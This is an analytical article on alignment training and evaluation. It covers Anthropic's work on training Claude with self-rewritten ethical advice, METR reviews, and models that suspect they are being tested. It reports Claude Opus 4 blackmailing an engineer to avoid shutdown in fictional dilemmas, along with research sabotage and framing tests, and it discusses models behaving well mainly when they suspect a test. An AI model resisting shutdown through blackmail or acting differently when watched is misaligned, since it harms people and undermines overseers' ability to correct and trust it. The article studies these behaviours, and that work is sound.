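In one evaluation, DeepSeek had human annotators compare V4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, without knowing which model had produced which result. V4 won or tied 63% of the time and lost 37%, so it won more often than it lost only if less than 26% of the comparisons were ties. With 30 tasks, the margin of error is about 17 points.

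V4 scored 1,554 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a public test of professional work, compared with 1,619 for Opus. That gap corresponds to V4 winning about 41% of comparisons with Opus. This result and DeepSeek's can both be right, since the tasks differ and DeepSeek chose its own set. Human ratings improve the evidence about how useful V4 is for Chinese office work, but they do not test whether V4 benefited from grading itself.

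### Training Claude on ethical advice

Anthropic's experiments grew out of an earlier project that placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could benefit from acting badly. In the best-known case, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to prevent such behavior, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic pretrained both models before publishing the dilemmas, so neither could have learned about them in pretraining.

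In the most efficient training data, Claude advised a user facing a dilemma. In one example, a security specialist at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to respond faster, but it leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

To produce this data, Claude wrote a request, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then reviewed the conversation against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Training on the rewritten answers is a form of self-refinement, much like the first stage of Constitutional AI in 2022. People wrote the constitution and designed the process, but Claude judged the individual answers.

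The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 acted badly after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
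| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice without Claude's final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

The final rewrite accounted for most of the benefit. Without it, the advice data lowered the rate only from 22% to 19%. Because the other stages stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence from a developer that a model's revisions of its own answers can improve a later model.

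Choosing good examples was less effective than rewriting them. For the second row, a model judge selected cases in which it judged that Claude had behaved well. When the researchers instead selected examples with the preference model used in Anthropic's RLHF training, the result was even worse. They think this preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. A training judge that is useful for ordinary chat can evidently be unreliable when the model has to act on its own.

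### Better test scores without better audits

The larger set of test-like cases and the advice data lowered the rate of bad actions on the three tests by about the same amount, so those tests alone would have made the two models look equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. There, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like cases brought no such improvement.

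Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases resembling the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases.

Who grades the blackmail test probably matters less than who grades a comparison of helpfulness, because it is fairly clear whether a model has sent a threat. The broader assessment requires more judgment, and if Claude models graded it, they were same-family judges. A general preference for Claude's style would not easily explain the gap between the two trained models, because Claude wrote the training answers for both. But a grader that looked for ideas from the constitution might favour the model whose training answers Claude rewrote to match the constitution. An unrelated judge or human readers could check for this.

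Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which Anthropic's models wrote. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though the stories did not target blackmail. On a smaller Claude model, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents describing different rules.

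Other results from Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the effects of alignment training can depend on narrow features of the context. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The results of the advice data are encouraging on the tests Anthropic chose, but they don't show that other training will generalize equally well.

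Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of better character because it had trained on cases like the test. The later models had not, so their scores are stronger evidence. However, their pretraining data may have described the blackmail scenario, a possibility that Kutasov and colleagues were careful to rule out in their experiments. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

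### Outside reviews

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined some of these developers' safety claims. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version of the report (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

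METR's October 2026 review bears most directly on alignment training. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It also considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

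Reviews of this kind also assess whole models, so they cannot isolate the effect of self-judged training. To do that, an outside group would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training used the model's own judgments.

### Models that suspect a test

A model could recognise a test it has read about, and later Claude models may have read about the blackmail scenario. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

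If the model suspects a test in a share a of cases, its measured rate of bad behaviour is

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀,

where m₁ is the rate when it suspects a test and m₀ the rate when it does not. Suppose a model suspects a test in 95% of test cases. It never misbehaves when suspicious but does so 10% of the time otherwise. The test then gives a rate of 0.5%. If the model were suspicious in only 10% of ordinary use, its true rate there would be 9%.

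A better grader would not correct this error. An unrelated model or a careful human would also arrive at 0.5%, because the model did behave well in almost every test. With self-preference or a shared bias toward long answers, by contrast, the judge scores the behaviour incorrectly.

Counting only the cases without suspicion is of limited help. In 1,000 test runs, the same invented model would produce only 50 such cases. Even if it behaved well in all 50, the researchers could not rule out that it misbehaves in as many as about 6% of cases without suspicion. Some of the 50 might also involve unexpressed suspicion.

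Training on cases that resemble a test could make the problem worse if the model learns to behave well mainly when a situation looks like a test. This would fit the gap Kutasov and colleagues found between the blackmail tests and the broader audits, although they did not check this explanation. Researchers could check it by varying how artificial a scenario looks while keeping the incentive to misbehave the same.
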